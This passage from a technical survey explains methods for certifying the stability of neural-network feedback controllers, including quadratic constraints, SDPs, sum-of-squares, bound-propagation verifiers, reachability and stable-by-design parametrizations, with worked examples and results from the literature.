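for all x and w that are not both zero. The first two terms are the change in V(x) = x² over one step. The last term cannot be negative when w = tanh(x) and |x| ≤ 1, so the change in V must be negative there. Control theorists call this device the S-procedure. It removes tanh from the problem and leaves a quadratic expression in two free variables. With λ = 1.2, the left-hand side is about −0.47x² − 0.05xw − 0.39w², which is negative as required. With the global sector, 0.76 becomes 0, and at w = 0 the left-hand side is 0.44x² whatever the value of λ.

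### What goes wrong with two neurons

The same controller can also be written with two neurons, as u = −1.9 tanh(x) + tanh(x). If each neuron has its own sector, the loop's factor is 1.2 − 1.9s₁ + s₂. In the real network s₁ always equals s₂, but the two constraints do not require this, so the proof must also cover the case where s₁ is at its lower limit and s₂ is 1. The factor is then below 1 only if the lower limit on s₁ exceeds 12/19, or about 0.63. This holds for |x| up to about 1.4, so the certified interval is less than a third as long as before, even though the controller computes the same function.

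Neurons in a trained network are rarely exact copies of each other, but they all depend on the same few state variables, and separate constraints ignore this. A further QC can restore part of the connection. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so any two neurons with inputs v₁ and v₂ satisfy

(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0.

If v₁ = v₂, this reduces to −(w₁ − w₂)² ≥ 0, so the outputs must be equal. But a network of 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs, and every added constraint enlarges the SDP.

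### The theorem of Yin, Seiler and Arcak

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) gives the best-known version of this method for whole networks. Its first theorem covers a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) controlled by a network of any depth. Let v be the list of inputs to every activation function in the network, and w the list of their outputs. Then u and v are linear functions of x and w, plus constants, and the only nonlinear relation is wᵢ = φ(vᵢ) for each neuron i.

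The next step is to feed the equilibrium x* through the network to obtain each neuron's equilibrium input and output. From here on, Δ denotes the deviation from these values. The engineer then chooses an interval around the equilibrium input of every first-layer neuron and calculates which inputs can reach the later layers, a simple form of bound propagation. Over its own interval, each neuron satisfies a local sector constraint

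(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0,

where αᵢ and βᵢ are the slopes of the two lines that enclose the curve.

The candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), and the SDP searches for the matrix P together with one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 per neuron. It requires that

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

for all deviations in x and w that are not all zero. After substituting the linear equations, the left-hand side is a quadratic form in those deviations, so the requirement is that a single symmetric matrix be negative definite. P and the multipliers enter that matrix linearly, which is why the search is convex.

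The local sectors hold only while the first-layer inputs stay in their intervals. A second condition therefore ensures that the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 contains only states that keep the inputs in those intervals. If Wᵢ is the row of weights leading into first-layer neuron i and rᵢ is half the length of its interval, the condition is WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ². The sectors then hold and V decreases throughout the ellipsoid, so by the Lyapunov theorem the ellipsoid is invariant and is a certified part of the region of attraction.

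Wider intervals leave room for a larger ellipsoid but loosen the sector bounds. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of widths and keeping the one that gives the largest region.

### Uncertain plants and constraints over time

Their second theorem allows for a plant that the engineer knows only approximately. Suppose a steering actuator adds an unknown error q to the command p, and that the error comes from a linear filter with gain at most 0.1. A QC at each instant would be wrong here, because a filter with memory can produce an error while the current command is zero. But if the filter starts at rest, then for every N

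Σ (0.01p(k)² − q(k)²) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to N.

This is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), which holds for the total accumulated over time. More general IQCs first pass p and q through a filter, so they can also describe time delays and other effects with memory.

The theorem adds the IQC's summand to the matrix inequality. Summing the resulting inequality over time, much as in the energy argument for dissipativity, gives V(N+1) ≤ V(0) − ε Σ‖x(k)‖² for some ε > 0, where V now also depends on the filter's state. V may rise at individual steps, but it never exceeds its starting value, and the state converges.

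IQCs can also sharpen the description of the activation functions. The "off-by-one" IQC uses the limits on a neuron's slope to relate its input and output at one step to those at the next. A sector bound alone would let the neuron jump between the sector's two boundary lines at every step, but the IQC rules out some of those jumps.

### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues tested the theorems on two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. One balances an inverted pendulum with a motor of limited torque. The pendulum's equation contains sin θ, so they treated θ − sin θ as a perturbation and bounded it for angles within 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees) of upright. They represented the torque limit with another sector. The SDP certified an ellipse of starting angles and speeds inside that range.

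This proof required the first-layer inputs to stay within ±0.1, where tanh differs from a straight line by at most 0.3 per cent. The first layer is therefore almost linear over the certified region.

The other controller keeps a car in its lane at 28 metres per second on a straight road. The certificate holds for every linear error in the steering with gain up to 0.1. With local sectors alone, the SDP had a solution only for first-layer inputs within ±0.67. Adding the off-by-one IQC raised this limit to ±1.4, where tanh is clearly curved, and enlarged the certified ellipsoid. Yin and colleagues use a determinant as a measure of volume, and it rose by a factor of about 3.4, from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of that determinant, so the region grew by a factor of about 1.9.

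### Bounding the controller as a whole

Another approach is to constrain the controller's overall behaviour instead of its individual neurons. In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) assume upper and lower bounds on each partial derivative of the controller, which is the rate at which one action changes with one observation. Moving the observations from zero to their current values one at a time splits each action into a sum of terms, and the derivative bounds place each term in a sector. An SDP with one multiplier per action-observation pair then bounds the gain of the loop.

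The size of this SDP doesn't depend on the number of neurons, and solving it doesn't require knowing the weights. The certificate therefore stays valid while training changes the network, as long as the derivatives stay within their bounds. However, the plant must already be stable without the learned controller. A Lipschitz bound such as |u| ≤ 0.9|x| permits u = 0, so it can't certify the loop with factor 1.2 above. In both of their experiments, Jin and Lavaei assumed a conventional stabilising controller and let the networks learn an additional action to improve performance.

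The experiments involved a formation of aircraft and a 39-bus model of the New England power grid. In both, each of several controllers receives measurements from only part of the system. The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant for which Jin and Lavaei could certify stability.

| Information in the certificate | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
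| Also the signs of derivatives seen in training | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The figures in the last row have weaker support than the others. Jin and Lavaei assumed that if a derivative had stayed positive over recent training iterations, it would never fall below a small negative margin. States that training did not visit could violate this assumption, just as the copied controller's error exceeded its bound once the state left the expert's path.

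Rescaling the networks' weights during training kept the controllers within the certified range. On the power grid, the resulting controllers reduced the penalty for a disturbance from the conventional controller's 50.8 to 23.9. Networks without the limit did slightly better at first, but after about 500 iterations they worsened until they began to destabilise the grid.

Jin and Lavaei also analysed how conservative their method is. For a linear plant, they prove that the SDP has a solution whenever the loop is stable for every member of a somewhat larger family, in which each term may be any component within its sector, including one with memory. If the SDP has no solution, some member of this family may destabilise the plant, even if the actual network does not.

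### Computing a Lipschitz constant with an SDP

Methods like this need a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network in use. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives about 3.0 for the controller −1.9 tanh(x) + tanh(x), although its slope never exceeds 0.9. Yin and colleagues mention work by Fazlyab and others from 2019 that uses QCs to obtain better bounds. The idea is to compare two inputs to the network. If Δ now stands for the difference between the two runs, every neuron satisfies

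Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0,

because its slope lies between 0 and 1. This is an incremental QC. An SDP can then look for the smallest L for which these constraints imply |Δu| ≤ L|Δx|. For the two-neuron controller the answer is 1.9, which improves on 3.0 but is still about twice the true value, again because the constraints treat the two neurons as unrelated.

Incremental QCs are also useful for designing controllers. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses them to turn the design problem into matrix inequalities, though this introduces some conservatism.

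### Exact descriptions of ReLU networks

Local sectors help with tanh because the curve is nearly straight close to zero. ReLU has a kink there, so its sector is still the one from 0 to 1 on any interval around zero, however short. For example, the controller u = −0.9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) equals −0.9x. With the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), it gives x(k+1) = 0.3x(k), which converges from every initial state. But separate sectors for the two neurons allow both to output zero at once, so they can't prove stability even locally.

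ReLU does have an exact description in polynomials. The output y equals ReLU(v) precisely when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0.

A set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities is called semialgebraic. For the two neurons above, these conditions force one output to be |x| and the other to be zero, which gives the factor of 0.3.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) extends a procedure that describes the whole closed loop in this way, for plants with polynomial dynamics. An SDP searches for a Lyapunov function among polynomials in the state and the neurons' outputs. The function can have kinks where neurons switch on or off because it may include their outputs. To guarantee that an expression is never negative, the SDP writes it as a sum of squares.

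No polynomial equation describes tanh exactly, so the procedure has to bound it, as sector methods do. Detailleur and colleagues therefore propose training controllers with the similar function cx/√(1 + c²x²), which has an exact description. They also extend the procedure to a broad class of networks with internal memory.

### A solution that proves nothing

Many controllers stabilise a plant only from states near the equilibrium, so the procedure also has a local version, which requires V to fall only inside a chosen region. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) shows with a simple example that a solution to this SDP is not enough to prove stability. In the loop x(k+1) = 2x(k), the state doubles at every step. Yet V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and it falls at every step that starts within 0.5 of zero,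 except at zero itself. V falls because it has a local maximum at the equilibrium and decreases as the state moves away.

Earlier users of the procedure avoided wrongly certifying such loops by solving a second SDP to find a set of the form V(x) ≤ γ that contains the equilibrium and lies inside the chosen region. In the example no such set exists, because any set of this form that contains zero extends beyond 2.8. They also generally restricted V to functions with a minimum at the equilibrium, such as xᵀPx. The procedure was therefore sound, but it searched few functions and enlarged the certified region only indirectly.

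Detailleur and colleagues fix this by requiring the chosen region itself to be invariant. Suppose V decreases at each step from every nonzero state in the region, but its minimum over the region is at a nonzero state. By invariance, the next state would also be in the region, and V would be lower there, which is a contradiction. The minimum must therefore be at zero, so V(x) − V(0) is a Lyapunov function. The region is now an unknown, which makes the problem non-convex. Their algorithm starts from a small region around the equilibrium and alternates between SDPs that can enlarge the region but never shrink it.

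The demonstration used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained to imitate a controller that plans ten steps ahead. Two more neurons limited its output. The plant is unstable, and no controller with this limit can stabilize it once its second state variable reaches 2. After seven rounds, the algorithm had certified a region smaller than the set of states from which the original controller can find a valid plan, though the region included some states outside that set.

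### Conservatism and size

Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding whether a loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron. An efficient method must therefore leave some stable loops uncertified, unless P = NP. Researchers can still find constraints that leave fewer of them uncertified. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derives IQCs for a single ReLU. These include all IQCs of the Zames–Falb type, the standard family for functions with limited slope, to which the off-by-one IQC belongs. In the paper's numerical examples, the new constraints certify larger stability margins, sometimes much larger. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) addresses the case of many ReLU neurons.

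Tighter descriptions make the SDP larger. In the first theorem of Yin and colleagues, the matrix inequality has one row per state variable and one per neuron, so it has 68 rows for a plant with four state variables and a network of 64 neurons. The matrix P is 4 by 4, with 10 distinct entries. The off-by-one IQC adds a state variable for each neuron, so P grows to 68 by 68, with 2,346 distinct entries. With 1,000 neurons, P would have about half a million distinct entries. A standard solver builds a matrix with one row and one column for each unknown, which would then take up about 2 terabytes.

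Sum-of-squares programs grow even faster with the degree of the polynomials. The closed-loop model of the small ReLU network above has about 30 variables, counting the states and neuron outputs at two successive steps. A general polynomial of degree six in 30 variables corresponds to a matrix with 5,456 rows, so Detailleur and colleagues used only some of the possible terms. They report that earlier work applied such programs to networks of up to several hundred neurons.

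## How can a stability condition be checked at every state?

A semidefinite program can prove that V falls throughout a region, but only if V has a form the program can handle, such as a polynomial. Another approach allows V to be almost any function a computer can evaluate, often a second neural network alongside the controller. Training produces the controller and a candidate V but does not guarantee that V satisfies the inequality. A separate program, the verifier, then divides the region into small pieces and tries to prove the inequality on each. It proves the candidate correct, finds a state where the inequality fails, or runs out of time.

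### Learning from counterexamples

In counterexample-guided synthesis, the verifier returns states where a candidate fails, and the learner uses them as training data for the next candidate. For the earlier loop a(k+1) = 0.5a(k) + 10b(k), b(k+1) = 0.5b(k), suppose the learner searches for a Lyapunov function of the form V = a² + pb², starting with p = 1. The verifier returns the state a = 0, b = 1, where V rises from 1 to 100.25. V falls at that state only if p exceeds 133.3, so the learner tries 134. The verifier then returns a = 7, b = 1, where V rises from 183 to about 216. V falls there only if p exceeds 177.7, so the learner tries 178. The verifier finds no more violations, because V falls at every state except zero when p is above 177.8.

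Chang, Roohi and Gao applied this cycle to neural networks in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They trained a controller together with a Lyapunov network, and used the solver dReal to search for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method produced only simple controllers and had difficulty with more than two state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the learned controller did not output the action that holds the plant still at the target state. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and the loop could not converge to it.

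Yang and colleagues avoid this by building some of the conditions into the formulas. Their controller outputs φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, clipped to the actuator's limits, where φ is the controller network and u* is the action that holds the plant at x*. The output at x* is therefore always u*. They construct V in a similar way, as the absolute value of such a difference plus a term that is zero at x* and positive everywhere else. This makes V zero at x* and positive elsewhere for any weights, so they only have to prove that V decreases.

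During training, a gradient-based search can replace the compute-heavy solver. The search starts from a large batch of states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation of the stability condition. This takes little compute on a graphics processor, and the verifier runs only after training.

### Three kinds of verifier

dReal is a satisfiability solver. It takes a formula such as "x is in the region and V does not fall at x" and looks for a state that makes the formula true. There are two possible answers. One is that no such state exists, which proves the condition. The other is that a violation exists if one loosens the inequalities by a small tolerance δ, which may or may not mean that the original condition fails. dReal accepts functions such as sine and tanh, but the formula contains the plant, the controller and V nested inside one another, and the solver slows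 down as it grows.

Mixed-integer programming suits ReLU networks. For a neuron whose input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y = ReLU(v) is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ uz and y ≤ v − l(1 − z)

for some z equal to 0 or 1. The variable z records whether the neuron is on. A solver then maximises the violation over all states and all values of the z's. With N neurons there are up to 2ᴺ combinations, although the solver can rule out many at once. The plant must be piecewise linear too, so an engineer has to replace a term such as sin θ with line segments.

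α,β-CROWN represents the third kind, which computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a box of inputs. Yang and colleagues ran it on controllers that another group had trained and verified with mixed-integer programming. For a pendulum with two state variables it was slower, at 11.3 seconds against 7.8. For a simplified aircraft with six it took 217 seconds against 1,935.

### Bounds and splitting

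The simplest way to bound a function is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with an interval. For x − x² on [0, 1], both x and x² lie in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic bounds the difference by [−1, 1], but the true range is [0, 0.25]. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so it allows x = 0 and x² = 1 at the same time.

Splitting the interval in half reduces the error. On [0, 0.5], the same calculation gives [0, 0.5] − [0, 0.25] = [−0.25, 0.5], and on [0.5, 1] it gives [0.5, 1] − [0.25, 1] = [−0.5, 0.75], so the function stays within [−0.5, 0.75] on the whole interval. Ten equal pieces give [−0.1, 0.35], and a hundred give [−0.01, 0.26]. The error shrinks with the width of the pieces because the two occurrences of x can differ by no more than that width.

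A verifier can cut some regions more finely than others. To prove that x − x² is below 0.3, it can discard [0, 0.25] immediately, since the upper bound there is 0.25, but it has to keep cutting around 0.5. Discarding the pieces that pass and halving the others is called branch-and-bound.

α,β-CROWN also uses better bounds, with straight lines in place of constants. On [0, 1], the curve x² lies below the line x and above the line x − 0.25. Substituting these gives

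x − x² ≥ x − x = 0 and x − x² ≤ x − (x − 0.25) = 0.25,

which is the exact range, without any splitting. The lines keep track of x, so its two occurrences cancel.

The same idea works for a network. If a ReLU's input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at most u(v − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the graph, and at least αv for any α from 0 to 1. The program starts at the final output and works backwards, replacing each operation with its upper or lower line, until it has a linear function of the state that lies below the original function. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner and is easy to calculate. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, computing the bound this way takes about as long as computing a gradient. The α in the program's name refers to slopes like the one above, which the program can adjust to tighten the bound, and the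 β refers to splitting on individual neurons instead of on the state.

The program bounds the whole stability condition, including the plant's equations, and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. When a box fails, the simplest rule is to cut its longest side. It often works better to cut the side along which the linear bound changes most.

### A condition that fits a box

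α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but a region of attraction usually has a curved boundary on which V is constant. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box B and then took the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ c that fitted inside it. This requires too much, because it does not matter whether V rises at states outside the certified region. It also certifies too little. Yang and colleagues give the example of a loop with two state variables that both shrink by a tenth at every step, with B the square from −1 to 1 and V the sum of squares. Every state in the square stays there and converges, but the earlier method certifies only the disc inside it, which is 79 per cent of the area.

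The condition in the tutorial, which comes from Yang and colleagues, is that every x in B satisfies

(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B) or V(x) ≥ ρ,

where V is continuous, zero at x* and positive elsewhere. For a state in B with V(x) < ρ, the second alternative fails, so the first must hold. That is the assumption of the Lyapunov theorem proved earlier, so the set of these states is invariant and every trajectory that starts in it converges to x*.

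In the cubic loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5x(k)³, V(x) = x² rises at x = 1.1, so the earlier method fails on the box from −1.2 to 1.2. The new condition holds on the whole box with ρ = 0.81 and κ = 0.18, the values used earlier to certify the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, because V is at least 0.81 everywhere outside that interval. Yang and colleagues find the largest ρ that works by running the verifier repeatedly and halving the range of possible values each time.

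g(x) must be in B because a discrete-time loop can jump over the boundary of B, and the condition does not cover states outside it. In continuous time, the state can only leave B by crossing its boundary, so it is enough to show that the motion never points outwards wherever V is below the certified level on a face of the box. However, the decrease condition is harder to check in continuous time because it involves the product of the gradient of V and the plant's velocity, and linear bounds on products are often loose.

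### Training with the verifier in mind

With this condition, Yang and colleagues certified a controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Verification took 1.1 hours. Under the earlier condition, the gradient search kept finding violations during training. They also certified a closed loop in which a quadrotor measures its surroundings with six lidar rays and another network estimates its state. This loop has eight variables, four of which are estimation errors, and its verification took 8.9 hours.

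A network can satisfy the condition and still be hard to verify if the verifier's bounds on it are loose. Certified training, which Shi and colleagues applied to Lyapunov functions in 2024, therefore trains the network on those bounds. The lower bound on each box is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise it. The training program splits any box where the bound stays negative. The tutorial reports that this made the planar quadrotor's controller five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

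The two-stage method of Li and colleagues aims at larger regions. It relies on a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. For each starting state x, the function

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt)

adds up the distance from the equilibrium along the whole future trajectory. The integral is finite for starts in the region of attraction and grows without limit as the start approaches the region's boundary, so W rises to 1 there. For example, the loop ẋ = −x + x³ converges to zero from any start strictly between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1.

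The first stage trains V to approximate W. The training states come partly from where V is below a threshold and partly from where it is close to 1, so training covers both sides of the estimated boundary. The box also grows whenever converging trajectories leave it. This matters in higher dimensions, where random sampling rarely hits the region. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the box.

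The second stage removes counterexamples. After the first stage alone, all sampled trajectories of the cart-pole converged, but the gradient search still found states where the condition failed. After both stages, the verifier certified the result in every run. The average certified region was about 330 times as large as the best from earlier methods. Verification with α,β-CROWN took about 21 hours, while dReal returned no answer. On systems with two variables, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds, and dReal took from 2 minutes to 11 hours.

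Li and colleagues report a region for the planar quadrotor that is 150,000 times as large as the previous best. A gradient search found no violation in it, but the verifier could not complete a proof, so the region is not certified. They proved invariance for a smaller set, V ≤ 0.2. A continuous trajectory can leave this set only by crossing the thin band where V is just above 0.2, so the verifier had to check only that band. The check still took 58 hours, and the proof does not show that trajectories inside the set converge. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches often still found violations.

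### Verifying contraction

Some controllers have to follow a changing path instead of settling at one point. Contraction is more useful for them because it brings all trajectories closer together, including the planned one. Distance may need to be measured differently at different states, so a contraction metric uses a positive definite matrix M(x) to assign the length √(vᵀM(x)v) to a small displacement v at the state x. The loop contracts at rate c in a region if these lengths shrink at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ while the trajectories stay there. This holds when a certain symmetric matrix, built from M and the derivatives of the loop's equations, has no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region.

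In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller and a metric together and prove this condition with bound propagation. The bounds give an interval for every entry of the matrix, and the proof must cover every matrix whose entries lie in those intervals. With ten state variables, the obvious method would check 2¹⁰⁰ extreme cases, more than 10³⁰. A theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

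The bounds also depend on how the matrix is written. In an example with one state variable, the standard formula gives bounds of −5.75 and 1.5, which do not prove contraction. An algebraically equivalent formula, with the terms multiplied out later, gives −5 and 0, which prove contraction. As with x − x², the bounds differ because of how often each variable appears.

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor with ten state variables. The region covers tilts of up to 22.5 degrees in two directions and thrusts within a third of the value needed to hover. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. If a sufficiently wide tube around a planned path lies inside the region, any trajectory that starts in the tube converges to the path. But they did not prove that the region is invariant, and some simulated trajectories left it before returning.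 The controller also does not enforce actuator limits.

### The largest certified systems

The table compares these results. The times for Harapanahalli and colleagues include training, and the others are for verification only.

| Source | System | Variables | What the proof shows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Convergence from a region | 1.1 hours |
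| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Convergence from a region | 8.9 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Convergence to a small set around the equilibrium | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Invariance of a set | 58 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Contraction while trajectories stay in a region | 11 minutes |

The largest loop here with a proved region of attraction has eight variables, and the largest with any of these certificates has ten. The need to split the state space into pieces limits the size. Cutting each side of a box into ten parts gives a million pieces with six variables and ten billion with ten variables. Branch-and-bound avoids most of these pieces only if its bounds are already tight on large ones.

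However, the number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. The quadrotor has ten variables, but only the thrust and two tilt angles enter its equations nonlinearly, and Harapanahalli and colleagues needed to split only the two angles, into 100 pieces in total. Much larger systems can also be certified when they are made of many similar parts. Zhou and colleagues, for example, certified a platoon of 50 vehicles one neighbourhood at a time.

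### Reachability over a finite horizon

Sometimes it is enough to know that a drone will not hit a wall in the next few seconds. Reachability analysis can check this without a Lyapunov function. It starts with a box of possible initial states and uses guaranteed bounds on g to calculate a box containing every possible next state. Repeating this gives a sequence of boxes, and if none overlaps the forbidden states, the loop is safe for that many steps.

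The boxes are usually larger than the true sets, and the excess can accumulate. For example, suppose each step of a loop rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees around zero and shrinks its distance from zero by a tenth. After one step, the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate becomes a slightly smaller square standing on its corner. The smallest upright box around it reaches from −1.27 to 1.27 in each coordinate. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that no real trajectory can reach. After ten steps, the calculation allows values up to about 11, although every real trajectory is within 0.5 of zero. This growth, called the wrapping effect, can make a stable loop look unstable.

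One remedy is to bound several steps together. In this example, ten steps rotate the square by 450 degrees and shrink it, so it ends upright. Linear bounds on the ten-step function then give the exact limits of ±0.35. For a neural controller, the combined function is more complicated, and its bounds loosen as the number of steps grows. Splitting the initial box helps, as does using shapes that fit the true set better than boxes, such as zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that can rotate with the set.

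A finite calculation can sometimes also prove that a loop stays bounded for all time. Here, every state that starts in the square from −1 to 1 is inside it again after ten steps, and therefore after every further ten.

### The states next to the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V cannot fall further, and close to it V falls by very little. For the loop x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) and V(x) = x², the decrease is 0.0199x² per step. With a solver tolerance of 0.001, this decrease is indistinguishable from zero when |x| is below about 0.22. Bounds have the same problem, because even a small error exceeds the true decrease close enough to x*.

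Many proofs therefore leave out a small neighbourhood or add a tolerance. An example program in the tutorial checks that V(g(x)) − 0.9V(x) is below 10⁻⁶. This implies that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, so for V(x) = x² the state ends up within about 0.003 of zero, but it does not prove convergence to the equilibrium. The two-stage method excludes a set of the form V(x) ≤ c and proves that trajectories enter it and stay there, which may be enough for an engineer if the set is small.

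A separate argument can cover the states near the equilibrium x*, where a smooth loop behaves almost like a linear one, whose stability is easy to prove. In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) add a quadratic term to the learned V and use bounds on the plant's first and second derivatives to ensure that V decreases in a neighbourhood of x*. dReal then has to check only the states further away.

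In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) obtain local stability from the structure of the controller, which adds a learned correction to linear feedback that stabilises the plant near the equilibrium. The correction shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance to the equilibrium, so the linear part dominates close enough to it, whatever the network's weights are. They don't specify how close that is in their theorem, and stability from further away depends on a condition that still has to be verified after training. In experiments with two state variables, they searched numerically for states where no control action makes the learned Lyapunov function V fall. They found none but note that this is not a formal certificate.

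### Rounding errors, software errors and proposals from language models

The theorems above concern exact real numbers, but computers round them. In the 32-bit format common on graphics processors, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a rise in V from 1 to 1.00000001 is lost. A verifier that ignores rounding could accept a false certificate. It can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or by requiring a margin larger than the accumulated rounding error. The controller on the robot also rounds, which is a separate error that acts as a small disturbance on the loop.

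Programming mistakes can be more serious. Yang and colleagues found that the code for the mixed-integer verifier in their comparison had skipped parts of the box for the six-variable aircraft. The corrected verifier could no longer certify that system.

Engineers can reduce the amount of software they have to trust by using a proof assistant such as Lean, in which a small core program checks every logical step. For V = a² + 178b² in the first example, the decrease in one step equals

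0.75(a − 20b/3)² + b²/6.

This is positive unless a and b are both zero, and Lean can confirm the identity using exact fractions. A certificate for a large neural network would need far longer calculations, so this method is most practical when the certificate is a short formula.

Such a check does not depend on where the formula came from, so a language model can propose the formula. In LLM2Cert (2026), language models suggest certificates, and solvers or Lean check them. A wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot pass a sound check. However, if the language model also writes the statement that Lean checks, that statement may describe a smaller region or a simpler plant than the engineer intended, and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

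## Can stability be built into a network before it is trained?

If a controller is verified only after training, the proof may fail or never finish, and any further training invalidates it. Control theorists can also start by describing a family of controllers that all stabilise the plant, and then let the training program search freely within that family.

For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), one such family is u = −(1.2 + tanh θ)x, where θ can be any number. The loop is then x(k+1) = −tanh(θ)x(k). Since tanh θ lies strictly between −1 and 1, the state converges to zero for every θ, so gradient descent can adjust θ for any goal, such as saving energy, without making the loop unstable. But this family contains only controllers that multiply the state by a constant. A useful family should be much richer, and ideally would contain every stabilising controller.

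### Acting on prediction errors

In the mid-1970s, Dante Youla's group and Vladimír Kučera each found a way to describe all the linear controllers that stabilise a given linear plant. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear plants and neural networks.

Suppose a disturbance d(k) acts on the plant above, so that x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + d(k). A simple base controller, u = −0.7x, already stabilises it. The engineer wants to add a learned action q(k) to improve performance:

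u(k) = −0.7x(k) + q(k), which gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + q(k) + d(k).

If the learned part receives the state, it can destabilise the loop. With q = 0.6x, for example, the factor becomes 1.1 and the state diverges. In the Youla scheme, the learned part, called Q, receives only the difference between the measured state and the state that a model predicted one step earlier. Barbara and colleagues call this difference a surprise. The model predicts 1.2x(k) + u(k), so the surprise is

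s(k+1) = x(k+1) − 1.2x(k) − u(k) = d(k).

The action u(k) cancels out, so Q's output does not affect its own future inputs. Disturbances affect the surprises, which affect Q, which affects the plant. If Q turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs, then q(k) is bounded, and so is the state, however strongly Q reacts.

Most controllers can't measure the whole state, so they use an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant and corrects its estimate x̂ with each new measurement. For a linear plant with measurements y = Cx + n, where n is noise, the two equations are

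x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + d(k),
x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + L(y(k) − Cx̂(k)).

Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's removes Bu(k), because the plant and the observer receive the same action. The estimation error x − x̂ therefore depends only on its starting value, the disturbances and the noise. The surprise is now y − Cx̂, which doesn't depend on the action either.

Conversely, any stabilising controller can be written in this form. For example, u = −x gives the loop factor 0.2. If the first surprise is defined as the initial state, Q can reconstruct the state from the surprises by running z(k) = 0.2z(k−1) + s(k). Q then outputs −0.3z(k), so the total action is −0.7x − 0.3x = −x. This Q is stable because u = −x stabilises the plant. The same construction for u = −0.1x, which does not stabilise the plant, gives an unstable Q with z(k) = 1.1z(k−1) + s(k). Searching over all stable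 Q is therefore the same as searching over all stabilising controllers.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Building stability into a network before training requires a large family of neural networks with memory that are all stable. Ordinary recurrent networks don't meet this requirement, because training can push their weights to values at which the internal state diverges. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) constructed a family in which every network is contracting, meaning that two copies given the same inputs converge to the same state even if they start in different ones.

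A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has an internal state z and a layer of neurons with outputs w. At each step the new state is a linear function of z, w and the input, plus constants, and so is the network's output. The neuron outputs solve the equation

w = σ(Dw + Cz + Es + c),

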